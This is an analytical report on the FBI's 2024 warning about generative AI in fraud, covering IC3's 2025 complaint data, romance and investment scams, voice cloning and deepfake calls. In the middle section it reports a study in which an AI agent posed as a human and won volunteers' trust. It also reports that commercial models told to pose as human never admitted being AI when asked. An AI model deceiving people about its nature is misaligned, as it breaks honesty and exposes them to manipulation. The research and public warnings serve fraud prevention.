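# The FBI's December 2024 warning on generative AI in financial fraud

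## What the FBI announced and what it has counted since

On 3 December 2024, the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the office of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that collects public reports of internet crime, published the warning *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* as public service announcement I-120324-PSA. It lists seventeen ways criminals use text, images, audio and video made with artificial intelligence (AI), and gives seven pieces of advice. The best known is to agree on a secret word with one's family and ask for it when a caller claims to be a relative. In April 2026, IC3 published its first official count of complaints that mention AI.

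Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns it has learned from examples. It includes chatbots that draft letters and programs that read a script in a particular person's voice. The FBI calls the output synthetic content, a term it also applies to real photographs and recordings altered with AI. The bureau's explanation of the technology is slightly inaccurate, because it says the software learns from examples "input by a user". That fits voice cloning, where the user supplies a recording of the voice to be imitated, but it fits an ordinary chatbot poorly, because the developer trained the chatbot on an enormous amount of text before anyone used it. A criminal therefore needs a sample of someone's voice to imitate it, but can get a fluent letter from a chatbot without supplying any examples.

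IC3 dates from May 2000. On its website, IC3 asks people to file a complaint even if they are unsure it qualifies, and warns that it cannot reply to every complaint. It now receives almost 3,000 a day, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. Analysts sort the complaints by type of crime, group related ones and refer them to law enforcement agencies in the United States and abroad. When a complaint arrives soon enough, the centre can also alert a bank and sometimes freeze the money.

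According to its brochure, IC3 also reviews the complaints for emerging threats and new trends, and publishes what it finds as public service announcements. The centre listed 37 of these for 2025, on subjects from cheque fraud by mail thieves to North Korea's theft of $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency. The announcements are advice to the public and have no legal force.

### The text of the announcement

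The FBI warned in December 2024 that generative AI lets criminals deceive more people, more believably and with less effort. Scale and believability are separate gains, although the warning's opening sentence presents them as if one produced the other. A criminal can send a hundred thousand crude messages or stage one polished video call. The FBI said the tools make fraud more believable by correcting the human errors that used to give it away. People who have learned to distrust clumsy English lose that clue when software writes the messages.

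The bureau also noted that making or sharing synthetic content is "not inherently illegal". The crime is using it for fraud or extortion. A portrait of a person who does not exist is lawful on a book cover, but it is part of a fraud on a dating profile used to steal people's savings. Knowing whether a sender used AI is therefore not enough to determine whether the sender is a criminal.

The seventeen examples stand under four headings:

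- **Text** has five. In one of them, criminals abroad use AI to translate their messages, so that American victims see fewer mistakes of grammar and spelling.
- **Images** has seven, the widest spread of the four. Criminals generate pictures of natural disasters or wars, for instance, to collect donations for charities that are fraudulent.
- **Audio**, which the FBI also calls "vocal cloning", has two. In the first, a short clip in a loved one's voice reports a crisis and asks for money at once.
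- **Video** has three, among them live video chats with a supposed company executive or police officer.

Twelve of the seventeen entries concern text and still images. Only one covers the cloned voice of a relative, the case the FBI's secret word is most obviously meant for.

The announcement does not indicate which of these frauds are common. It contains no figures, and it gives a chatbot on a fraudulent website the same weight as a forged driving licence or a faked kidnapping. It names no victim, defendant or case, and its running text cites no complaint, prosecution or study for any of the seventeen uses. Four footnote markers are attached to the remark about legality and the terms "social engineering", "spear phishing" and "non-delivery schemes". The FBI introduced the examples as ways in which criminals "may use" generative AI but then wrote each one as fact, so a reader cannot tell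 what investigators had seen from what they expected to see.

The warning's lack of numbers is excusable because IC3 did not yet track AI as a category. In the 2025 report, the tables that compare three years of complaints from older people mark the AI figures for 2023 and 2024 as not captured. A warning can also be useful without statistics if the dangers in it are real. The lack of cases and sources is harder to excuse, since IC3 received hundreds of thousands of complaints a year and could have described a few of them without names.

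The announcement ends with a request that victims report to IC3. The FBI asked for the criminal's name, telephone number and addresses; the date, type and amount of each payment, with account numbers and cryptocurrency addresses; and a description of the contact, including how it began, what reason the criminal gave for needing money and what the victim handed over. It did not ask whether the victim thought AI had played a part, or why, though a victim can volunteer this under "any other details". The omission matters because the later count depends on what victims happened to write.

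Criminals have since used the reporting system itself to lure victims. *The FBI warns that scammers are impersonating its agents to rob victims* (Komando, 2026) describes an FBI alert of 20 July 2026 about AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials and copies of the IC3 website, both aimed at people who had already lost money. IC3 states on its real site that it never contacts anyone directly for information or money.

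### Other official warnings

The FBI had written about synthetic content before. Its June 2023 alert, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content and Sextortion Schemes*, focused on sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual pictures of a victim unless the victim pays or sends more of them. The FBI reported that criminals were now taking harmless photographs, usually from social media, and altering them into explicit ones that looked real. The victims included children, and many victims did not know the pictures existed until someone else told them.

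That alert gives no number either, but it does show where the information came from. The FBI wrote that as of April 2023 it had seen a rise in victims reporting fake images, and that the criminals in those reports demanded money, gift cards or genuine sexual pictures. None of the seventeen uses in the 2024 announcement has that much support, and this crime gets only one line, under images. The 2024 announcement covers more uses in less detail, perhaps as one would expect from a general warning.

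The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and other derivatives markets, soon cited and linked to the announcement in a customer advisory, *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud*. The advisory repeats much of the FBI's list, including the translated messages and the photos and videos that "prove" an online contact is real. The commission's education office applied the list to frauds in which a criminal befriends the victim and then recommends an investment, and added that free software can change a person's face during a live video chat.

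CFTC staff wrote that criminals were increasingly using generative AI in these frauds, and attributed this to the FBI. But the FBI had not compared use over time. It had listed ways criminals use the technology, without dating them or measuring how often they occurred. The trend may well have been real, but the announcement is not evidence for it.

### The first official count

IC3 released its report on 2025 in April 2026, with a separate section on AI for the first time. The section links to the 2024 announcement as further reading. In 2025 IC3 received 22,364 AI-related complaints, meaning complaints whose text refers to artificial intelligence, with losses of $893.3 million. These were about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints it received about all internet crime, and about 4% of the $20.877 billion in losses.

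The table gives the AI-related figures for six types of crime. The last column, calculated from the report's general figures, shows the share of each crime's total losses reported in complaints that mention AI.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to this crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
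| Tech/customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence/romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment scams, in which a criminal persuades the victim to put money into something false or misrepresented, account for about 71% of the AI-related losses. They are also the largest category in IC3's overall figures, with 41% of losses. The average loss is about $145,000 in investment complaints that mention AI, compared with $118,500 in all investment complaints. Complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency account for $741.6 million, or 83% of the AI-related losses.

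Business email compromise is a distant second. A criminal poses as an executive or a supplier, often from a hijacked email account, and gets a company to send money to the wrong account. Only 135 of these complaints mention AI, but the average loss in those is about $224,000.

The frauds that people tend to associate with AI account for much less of the money. IC3's "Confidence/Romance" category covers romance scams, in which a criminal builds a false relationship with the victim and then asks for money, and distress scams, in which a criminal calls or writes pretending that a relative is in an emergency. Losses from all AI-related complaints in that category came to $19.0 million. The FBI put distress scam losses at just over $5 million, but its wording leaves unclear whether that figure covers only complaints that mention AI or every distress scam reported to IC3. If it covers only AI-related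 complaints, distress scams make up roughly a quarter of the $19.0 million, and if it covers all distress scams, the AI-related share is smaller. Either way, AI-related distress scams account for well under 1% of the AI-related total.

Dollar losses are a poor measure of the harm some of these crimes cause. Extortion has the second-highest number of AI-related complaints but one of the lower losses, and another 763 complaints fall under harassment and stalking. A teenager whose classmates receive a fake nude picture may lose no money, yet the 2023 alert was about this sort of harm.

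People aged 60 and over filed about 20% of all complaints to IC3 in 2025 but only 14% (3,143) of the AI-related ones. Their share of AI-related losses was 39%, close to their share of losses overall. Criminals may use AI on older people less often, or older victims may be slower to suspect it or less likely to mention it. IC3's definition of an AI-related complaint makes it impossible to tell from the complaints which explanation is right.

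### How far the count can be trusted

IC3 labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. Nobody has to establish that the criminal used AI, which would be impossible for most complaints.

Some real cases will therefore be missing from the count. A person who spends months messaging a chatbot, believing it to be human, has no reason to mention AI when reporting the fraud. Victims are less likely to report AI when the deception is more convincing. AI-written text is probably the most underreported, because a well-written message looks the same whether a person or a machine wrote it, while a fake video may flicker.

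Other complaints will be counted by mistake. A victim may take a human impostor on a bad line for a cloned voice. Someone who puts money into a fake fund that promises profits from "AI trading" will very likely mention AI in the complaint, even if the criminals wrote the whole pitch themselves. IC3 gives no figure for such cases, but investment complaints account for most of the losses, so a modest number of mistaken ones could change the total a good deal. The loss figures also include each complaint's full loss, even if the criminals used AI only to tidy up a profile picture.

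The FBI stressed only the AI-related cases missing from its count. In its report, it compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap between the two figures cannot show it, because the gap would look the same if most investment scammers had not used AI. The true AI-related loss could be almost any amount below $8.6 billion, including less than $632 million.

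Most press coverage also overstated what the label shows. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the total "a floor, not a ceiling", which would be right only if every complaint in it really involved AI. Matishak, in *FBI: Cyber fraud surges to $17.6 billion in losses*, wrote of complaints "involving the use of AI", a stronger claim than the label supports. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* defines the figure correctly in its opening, but its headline misstates it. The FBI's own inconsistent wording partly excuses the reporters. For figures based on the same label, it wrote of scams "involving AI" in one place, a "likely AI-nexus" in another and a "reported AI-nexus" in a third.

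The rows of the AI table also don't add up to its totals. They sum to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves nearly 8,900 complaints (40% of the total) and about $95 million without a crime type. The rows of the general table for all internet crime fall short too, by about 240,000 complaints (24%) and $582 million (3%). IC3 does not explain the discrepancy in the report. Under its rules, the AI rows should add up because each complaint has exactly one crime type and staff can apply the AI label only after choosing that type.

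The AI and cryptocurrency sections also disagree on complaints that mention both. The AI section lists 7,623, with losses of $658.7 million, while the cryptocurrency section lists 8,712, with losses of $741.6 million. The AI section's tables may have left out complaints that still had no crime type, though this is a guess. The shares given above for single crime types are therefore approximate. Some of the AI-related losses, and some of the general losses they are divided by, are not assigned to a crime type, and assigning them could raise or lower any of the shares.

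The count also can't show a trend yet, because it covers only 2025. The report on 2026 will add a second figure, but a rise would be hard to interpret. Criminals may be using more AI, but the public also hears more about it, partly from the FBI, and people who have heard of voice cloning are more likely to mention it in a complaint.

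## Generated text and images in romance, investment and identity fraud

Investment scams account for most of the AI-related losses in IC3's count, and some of the most damaging begin as a friendship or a romance. A stranger spends weeks winning the victim's affection and then recommends an investment that does not exist. This is commonly called "pig butchering", but Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, call it romance baiting because they find the older term dehumanising. They interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Of the workers, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. They found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the accounts come largely from people who got out.

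### From the first message to the blocked withdrawal

The victim first sees a dating or social network profile of someone attractive and well off. The FBI said in its announcement that criminals use AI to create such profiles in large numbers and to generate the photographs. Earlier scammers used pictures of real people, which a suspicious victim could sometimes trace with an image search, but a newly generated face has no original to find. Inventing the character still takes some human cunning. One trafficking survivor described playing a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask much about the work and it made her look as if she did not need their money.

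The first message may be a text apparently meant for someone else. Over a few pleasant conversations, the scammer learns the victim's age, job, city, family background and experience of investing. This feels to the victim like getting acquainted, but the scammer's team uses the answers to decide whether the victim has enough money to be worth the time. If so, the scammer suggests moving to an encrypted app, out of reach of the original platform's fraud controls.

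The announcement says AI helps scammers write messages faster and translate them better at this stage. Translation is probably the bigger gain, since workers could already reply quickly by copying and pasting from prepared scripts. Insiders described using ChatGPT to write fluently to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian.

Weeks or months of daily messages follow. The new friend shares the victim's interests, asks about their day and occasionally mentions how well an investment has done. The victim believes that one person is writing, though several workers may share the conversation. The researchers began asking specifically about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate their drafts and to suggest replies to messages they pasted in from the victim. A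 worker still copied each reply into the chat. The FBI's list includes chatbots only on fraudulent websites, where they prompt visitors to click malicious links. It does not include a chatbot that conducts the romance.

A victim may eventually want proof that the online friend is real. Scammers once relied on stolen pictures, so a request for a particular pose could expose them. The FBI warned that they can now generate photographs to send in private, and some also fake short video calls. Burkova (2026) reported in the Russian-language *Kuban Court Jails Nigerian Who Posed as Kerem Bürsin* that a man used AI to create images of a Turkish actor while writing to a woman in Krasnodar for several months. She lost just over 3 million roubles, and he was sentenced to three and a half years.

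Next the friend offers to teach the victim to invest, usually in cryptocurrency, and recommends a trading site. The site is fake and displays whatever balance the criminals choose. AI can write its text, according to the announcement, but that saves the criminals little because they could already buy a complete site. One trafficking victim said a copy of such a site, with versions for phones and computers, cost a little over $200 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. The fraud victim deposits a small sum, sees the displayed balance grow and can often withdraw some real money. That withdrawal is probably the most convincing evidence the victim gets that the site is real, and it requires no AI.

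By now a senior member of the gang has taken over the conversation and presses the victim to deposit more before some opportunity closes. The victim discovers the fraud when trying to withdraw a large amount. The site reports a fee, a frozen account or a system error, and the victim may pay again to release money that the criminals have already taken. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The announcement lists no use of AI for this stage, and insiders said managers trusted only their most skilled people with it.

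### The same plot at a lower cost

Gangs have run every step of this scam without AI, but AI could reduce the labour involved. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contacts and trust-building conversations. Nearly all of this work was done by text, and much of it was scripted. Software that did it would let a gang run many more conversations at once, without a crowded compound that police could raid.

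As of 2025, though, Gressel and colleagues had heard of no operation that had automated the whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said this was because trafficked workers still cost less than access to the AI models. Only a minority described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using AI to keep up conversations with several victims at once. The researchers predict that automation will spread as AI prices fall, which seems likely.

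Research on phishing, in which a deceptive email tries to get people to click a harmful link, gives a better idea of the costs. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Generic emails got 3.9% of recipients to click, and those written by AI did not do much better than those written by people. When AI used information from web searches to tailor each email to its recipient, 10.0% clicked. The tailoring cost about 3 cents an email, or roughly 30 cents per click. Emails that people tailored by hand did far better, at 24.2%, but people could not write thousands of them at that price.

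Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found no gap between emails written by AI and those written by human experts. Of the people sent each kind, 54% clicked, against 12% in the control group. But the study divided 101 participants among four groups, so three people could shift a group's figure by more than ten percentage points. The larger study used only models that run on an attacker's own computers and made little effort to optimise them, and better ones might do as well as people. Clicking a link also doesn't mean that someone would hand over their savings.

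### Whether AI conversation wins trust

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a machine could do the trust-building. They told volunteers, most of them from a university community, that they would chat with two people over WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a person with six hours of training, but the other was in fact an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with delays and small typing errors added to make it seem human. Both followed a plan adapted from scammers' playbooks but limited to friendship. Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, 10 withdrew, leaving 22 in the final analysis.

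On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The request stood in for a scammer recommending a trading site. About ten volunteers (46%) complied with the AI partner's request, and about four (18%) complied with the human's. The volunteers also gave the AI higher scores for overall trust (p = 0.007, so a gap at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time if the partners were equal). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and the feeling of connection. Its lead on reliability and on a scale of online trust was too small to rule out chance. Volunteers sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

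The app figures are the most striking result but also the weakest. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app itself. The difference was also only six people. The human partners were beginners doing this as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas real scammers have months of practice and often face violence if they miss their quotas, so the study may have compared the AI with people who were less skilled than real scammers. The volunteers also risked no money, and because they had agreed to chat every day, the study cannot show whether an AI would have held their interest after a stranger's first text.

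The study shows that an AI could keep up a week-long friendship by text with people who took it for human and warmed to it. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers put this down to hindsight, but the volunteers may also have noticed oddities all along and had no reason to think they mattered. Asking outright would not have helped. In separate tests, three commercial models told to pose as human never disclosed that they were AI, even when the researchers asked repeatedly.

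A larger study, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this result. In it, 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to set questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers had been written in advance by either people or PaLM 2, a Google model that was already old when the study appeared. When the questions were personal and the students thought the partner was human, the AI's answers produced more closeness than the human ones (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). The AI had no advantage in small talk. Its answers to the personal questions contained more about feelings, relationships and its invented self, and students felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Students felt less close to partners they believed were AI, but scammers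 would not disclose that they were using it.

The researchers collected the data in spring 2024, matched students with partners of the same gender and excluded romance, so the study is not a replication. They also measured closeness, not trust. They had planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but nearly half the students handed over the maximum amount, which left too little variation to analyse.

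### Investment clubs

The FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs* (July 2025) describes an investment scam that needs neither a romance nor a fake trading site. The victim answers an advertisement or an "accidental" text and joins a group of fellow investors on a messaging app, some of whom may be bots or fake accounts. The organisers, who may pose as a real brokerage or a well-known analyst, already control much of a cheap stock. Over weeks or months they encourage members to buy it, which pushes up the price, and then sell their own shares. Because the shares and the rising price are real, this fraud is harder to recognise than a site with invented balances.

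The FBI said complaints about this scheme, known as ramp-and-dump, had risen by at least 300% from 2024, but it did not give the number of complaints. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, dated a jump in similar complaints to autumn 2023 in its alert *Social Media ‘Investment Group’ Imposter Scams Continue to Rise*. The FBI's alert did not mention AI. AI is well suited to filling a chat group with fake enthusiasts, but hired people with scripts can do it too, and the rise in complaints does not show which the criminals used.

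### Fake identity documents

The 2024 announcement lists fake driving licences and fake law enforcement credentials in a single entry, but criminals use them on very different audiences. A scammer posing as a police officer may send the victim a picture of a badge. The victim has probably never examined a real one and may be frightened, so a mediocre fake is enough. Anyone competent with photo-editing software could make one long before generative AI.

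Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges let people open an account remotely by sending a photograph or scan of an identity document. A bank is harder to fool than an individual because human reviewers and software look for inconsistencies in the image, and the bank can compare it with everything else it knows about the customer. Three weeks before the FBI's announcement, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, warned banks about AI-made documents in *Fraud Schemes Involving Deepfake Media Targeting Financial Institutions* (FinCEN, 2024). It said that banks had filed more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving identity documents. Some criminals had opened accounts with these documents and used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds.

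According to FinCEN, banks often caught the fakes when they rechecked the documents a customer had used to open an account. Those fakes had passed the first check, and nobody knows how many passed the second. An image search may find the customer's face in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. The person in the photograph may look far too young for the date of birth, or two documents may contradict each other. FinCEN also recommended live video checks, though it acknowledged that criminals can fake video too, and it advised banks to be suspicious of customers who keep reporting technical glitches.

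Other checks rely on account activity rather than the picture. Warning signs include a login from an unexpected place, a burst of payments from a new account, and money that leaves as soon as it arrives for an overseas cryptocurrency exchange or gambling site. None of these signs proves fraud, but they should remain useful as generated images improve, because even a perfect fake passport doesn't hide them.

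FinCEN also asked banks to put a particular code in every report of a suspected deepfake. The code let the Treasury find and count such reports, though the alert contains no count.

The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026) that Yurii Nazarenko of Ukraine had admitted running OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of fake documents. Between about 2021 and 2024, customers used it to generate at least 10,000 of them, including driving licences for all fifty US states and passports for about 56 other countries. Customers could make a document look like a flat scan or a snapshot taken on a table, and could order up to 1,000 at once. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that the judge considered the year he had already served sufficient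 punishment.

Law360 calls the site AI-driven, but the prosecutors did not mention AI in their announcement. Nazarenko's account explains how both descriptions can be fair. He told Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, that he began by editing documents by hand in Photoshop, sometimes spending a week on one. Templates made this faster, and then he built a website that filled in the customer's details automatically. He added generative AI only after that, when ordinary programming had already done much to let anyone produce a forged document by filling in a form, for about $15 each.

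### Other uses of generated images

The FBI gave the remaining image frauds one line each. Generated pictures probably add little to a fraudulent charity appeal, since real news photographs would work as well. Criminals also generate images of celebrities promoting counterfeit goods or goods that never arrive. They use generated images to manipulate markets too, since a picture may move a price before traders find out it is false. AI probably makes the most difference in sextortion, because a criminal without a genuine explicit picture of the victim once had to bluff or know how to forge one.

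## Cloned voices and fake video in emergency calls and impersonation

A romance scammer usually plays a stranger, so the victim has no original to compare the face with. A relative's cloned voice is harder to pass off because the victim may have known that person for decades, but the victim has to judge it over the phone, in seconds, and often in a panic.

### How voice cloning works

Developers train a voice-cloning program on recordings of many speakers, so it can already produce fluent speech before anyone gives it a voice to imitate. When a user supplies a sample, the program converts it into numbers that describe the voice, including its pitch, timbre and accent. The user then types a sentence, and the program generates speech that matches both the words and the description. The clone can say things the person never said because the program generates new audio instead of splicing together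 pieces of the sample.

A short sample is enough to clone a voice because it only has to show what is distinctive about that voice. Swartz, Marwick and Larson (2025) write in *ScamGPT* that a passable copy requires a few minutes of audio. In CNN's *'Mom, these bad men have me'* (2023), the Berkeley computer scientist Hany Farid said that less than a minute was enough for a reasonably good one, and that some people claimed to need only a few seconds. These estimates probably differ partly because people have different standards for a good copy. A telephone line strips detail from any voice, so a clone that would sound wrong on a podcast may pass in a call. Criminals search social networks for suitable clips, according to CSBW's *Wie Cyberkriminelle unsere Sinne herausfordern* (2026), a leaflet from a German state cybersecurity agency.

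Farid said in 2023 that cloning a voice cost as little as $5 a month. Consumer Reports (2025) later examined six free or cheap services and found that many lacked basic precautions against abuse. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that the testers easily cloned a voice from public audio with four of the six, which had no technical check to ensure that the speaker had agreed.

The simplest way to use a cloned voice is to generate a few sentences beforehand and play them during the call. Both audio entries in the FBI's announcement describe such clips. A clip cannot answer an unexpected question, so to hold a conversation, someone has to type replies during the call or use a program that converts his speech into the cloned voice as he talks. Both methods take time, and Germany's federal cybersecurity office lists a noticeable delay as a sign of a cloned voice. Notebookcheck, a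 technology site, argued in 2026 that the delay had disappeared.

### The distress call

In a typical distress scam, an older person gets a call from someone who sounds like a grandchild in tears. The caller claims to have crashed a car or been arrested, and says only a few words before someone else comes on the line. *Grandparent scams*, an advice page from York Regional Police in Canada, describes this second speaker as someone posing as a police officer, lawyer or government official. The impostor tells the victim to keep the matter secret and act fast. The victim then withdraws cash and hands it to a courier.

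A short clip is enough because there is a second speaker. A crying relative has an excuse for saying little and sounding odd, and the "lawyer", whose voice the victim has never heard, can answer all the questions. The Austrian Interior Ministry describes a version in which a calm stranger does the talking from the start and the familiar voice is heard only in the background.

The fraud depends on secrecy because a single call to the real grandchild would end it. Hamilton Police's *Project Sharp* describes a Canadian group that police began investigating in 2022. Its members posed as officers or lawyers and sent couriers to collect the "bail". According to OrilliaMatters, they told victims that a "gag order" prevented them from speaking to anyone.

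These scams don't require AI. A caller could always sob "Grandma, it's me" and wait for the victim to supply a name. The kidnapping version, in which a second speaker claims to be holding the relative for ransom, is more than 20 years old, according to IT Brew's *AI has the potential to fuel cyber-kidnapping in the US*. An FBI investigation in Los Angeles between 2013 and 2015 traced most cases to Mexican prisons. Swartz and colleagues list these "virtual kidnappings" among the new scams that AI made possible, but only the likeness of the voice is new, since earlier criminals played generic recordings of people screaming.

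Even a poor imitation of a child's voice can work on a frightened parent. One mother told AARP, the American organisation for older people, that she heard something like "Mommy, Mom" and thought it might be one of her children. A man then threatened to cut off part of her daughter's body.

### Jennifer DeStefano's call

The best-known account comes from Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona, who testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 13 June 2023. On 20 January that year, she had just arrived at her younger daughter's dance studio when she got a call from an unknown number. Her other daughter, 15-year-old Brianna, was away training for a ski race. DeStefano testified that she answered on the last ring because such calls "can often be a hospital or a doctor", Courthouse News reported.

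DeStefano heard Brianna's voice, sobbing. She testified, according to CBN's *'Parent's Worst Nightmare'*, that she thought nothing of it at first and casually asked what had happened. The voice cried that she had messed up. Then a man told the girl to lie down and put her head back, and DeStefano assumed rescuers were carrying Brianna off the mountain.

The man then told DeStefano that he had her daughter and would drug the girl and leave her in Mexico if DeStefano called anyone. He demanded $1 million, but lowered the amount to $50,000 when DeStefano said she did not have it. They discussed a wire transfer until he decided that the police could trace it. He then said he would pick DeStefano up in a white van, put a bag over her head and drive her somewhere to hand over cash.

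Other mothers at the studio were already helping. One rang the emergency number, and the dispatcher recognised the scam at once, but DeStefano would not believe it because the crying sounded so much like Brianna. She kept muting the phone to talk to the others and then stalling the man. According to KGUN 9's *Mother falsely told her daughter was kidnapped in AI scam*, someone reached her husband, who said Brianna was safe. Brianna then told her mother the same. The call lasted less than four minutes.

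The call followed the old script closely, with a few words from the girl and all the bargaining from the man. The mother who called the emergency number told the dispatcher that the man would not let DeStefano talk to her daughter. He would have had to refuse whether the voice was a clip or an accomplice crying in the background.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), lists DeStefano as the victim of an "AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam", but when CNN reported her story earlier that year, police had not verified that AI was used. Farid said that, as far as he knew, software at the time could not reproduce the emotions of a terrified child, though he could not rule it out. DeStefano never worked out how the criminals might have obtained a sample of Brianna's voice, although Brianna had a public Instagram account with videos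 from her races.

DeStefano also said that Brianna is not a screamer and usually tries to contain her feelings. The wailing was out of character, but together with the voice it convinced DeStefano. A good clone could have had that effect, but so could a stranger's sobs, because she already feared a skiing accident. Given Farid's doubts, a stranger is at least as plausible as a clone.

### Whether anyone can confirm a clone

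Few people record a call from an unknown number, so the victim's memory is usually the only evidence of how the voice sounded. To confirm cloning, police would need a recording, the software and voice samples on a suspect's computer, or a believable confession. In DeStefano's case, the police had audio of the emergency call, in which another mother explains what is happening while DeStefano shouts in the background.

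Police statements about other cases tend to report beliefs rather than confirmed use of AI. The RCMP (2023), Canada's national police, arrested a man in Newfoundland after someone received calls from a supposed grandchild and lawyer asking for bail money. The police said the scammer was "believed" to have used technology to mimic the grandchild. Royal Newfoundland Constabulary's *RNC Warns of Ongoing Grandparent Scam* (2025) describes a woman who agreed to pay after hearing what she "believed to be" a relative pleading. In *Bay Area mom loses thousands in fake kidnapping call*, Bîzgă (2026) wrote that criminals "allegedly" used AI on a Californian who lost about $5,400.

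Outside sources can also add the AI label to a case. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over distress scams that had taken more than $21 million from older Americans. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has a copy of USA Today's *Scammers accused of preying upon worried grandparents* (2025) under a heading in which the ring "allegedly used AI voice cloning". But in Orrick's *FCC issues consumer alert on “grandparent scam” robocalls targeting the elderly* (2025), the mention of cloning comes from a consumer warning that a regulator issued at about the same time. WBHM's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* also mentions cloning as a general warning from the authorities. The ring started in summer 2021, before cheap voice cloning was common, so it probably did not depend on the technology.

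Some people who study these frauds play down the cloned ransom call. The introduction to Computer Says Maybe's *Gotcha! ScamGPT w/ Lana Swartz & Alice Marwick*, a podcast with two of the primer's three authors, says listeners probably won't get one. In the University of Virginia's *How is AI enhancing scams?*, Swartz called voice-cloned grandparent scams important but said they get the headlines while AI also assists other frauds, such as romance baiting. An FBI spokeswoman told CNN in 2023 that the bureau had seen no rise in virtual kidnappings since AI tools arrived. IC3 reported roughly $5 million in distress scam losses for 2025, which also suggests that the problem is fairly small in financial terms.

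Still, Hong Kong police found that criminals used cloned voices in a 2024 theft from the engineering firm Arup. Distress scammers have probably tried it too, but nobody knows what share of distress scam calls use a cloned voice.

### Voices used against bank accounts

The FBI also said that criminals get into bank accounts with AI-generated clips of the account holder's voice, but it did not explain how. One possible target is a system that recognises customers by voice. It compares the caller's voice with a stored numerical description of the customer's voice, and a good clone should come close to that description. Another possible target is a call-centre employee, who wouldn't know what the customer sounds like. A clone probably helps less with an employee, because a confident caller with the right account details might succeed in his own voice.

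An executive at Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, told Axios that criminals were targeting call centres to take over accounts. He has a commercial interest in the subject, and taking over an account does not necessarily involve a cloned voice. Banks often record their calls, so cloning should be easier to confirm in those calls than in a scam call to a relative.

### Executives on video

People usually cite the Arup case as an example of the live video chats on the FBI's list. China Daily (2024) reported that an Arup employee in Hong Kong received messages from someone posing as the chief financial officer, who proposed a confidential transaction. His doubts faded when he joined a video conference that appeared to show the officer and several colleagues, but every other participant was fake. He sent HK$200 million, about $25 million, in 15 transfers.

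The conference was pre-recorded, however. According to the police account in *Deepfake scam video cost company $26M*, the criminals made the deepfakes in advance from YouTube video and audio of the executives, and there was no dialogue with the employee. Hong Kong's security secretary also called the conference pre-recorded in The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. Like the distress call, such a conference can work with the familiar person saying very little. A police superintendent explained in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* that the scammers say they are swamped, give their instructions and leave before anyone asks for clarification.

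Later accounts often omit that the deepfakes were recorded. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Voice Cloning Scams More Convincing; Don’t Panic* describes what is evidently the same theft as "real-time voice cloning". The case shows that recorded deepfakes can help steal an enormous sum, but it does not support the FBI's claim about live chats.

A failed attack in 2024 is better evidence of a live fake. A Ferrari executive stopped a voice-clone attack by asking the caller a question, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. The criminals were apparently trying to hold a conversation, though without video.

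Estimates of how common such attacks are differ. In the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a legislator cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams there in early 2024. The security secretary counted three cases since the previous year, including one in which a gang used face-swapping software to apply for loans. The study may have included failed attempts that nobody reported to the police.

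### Video as proof and as advertising

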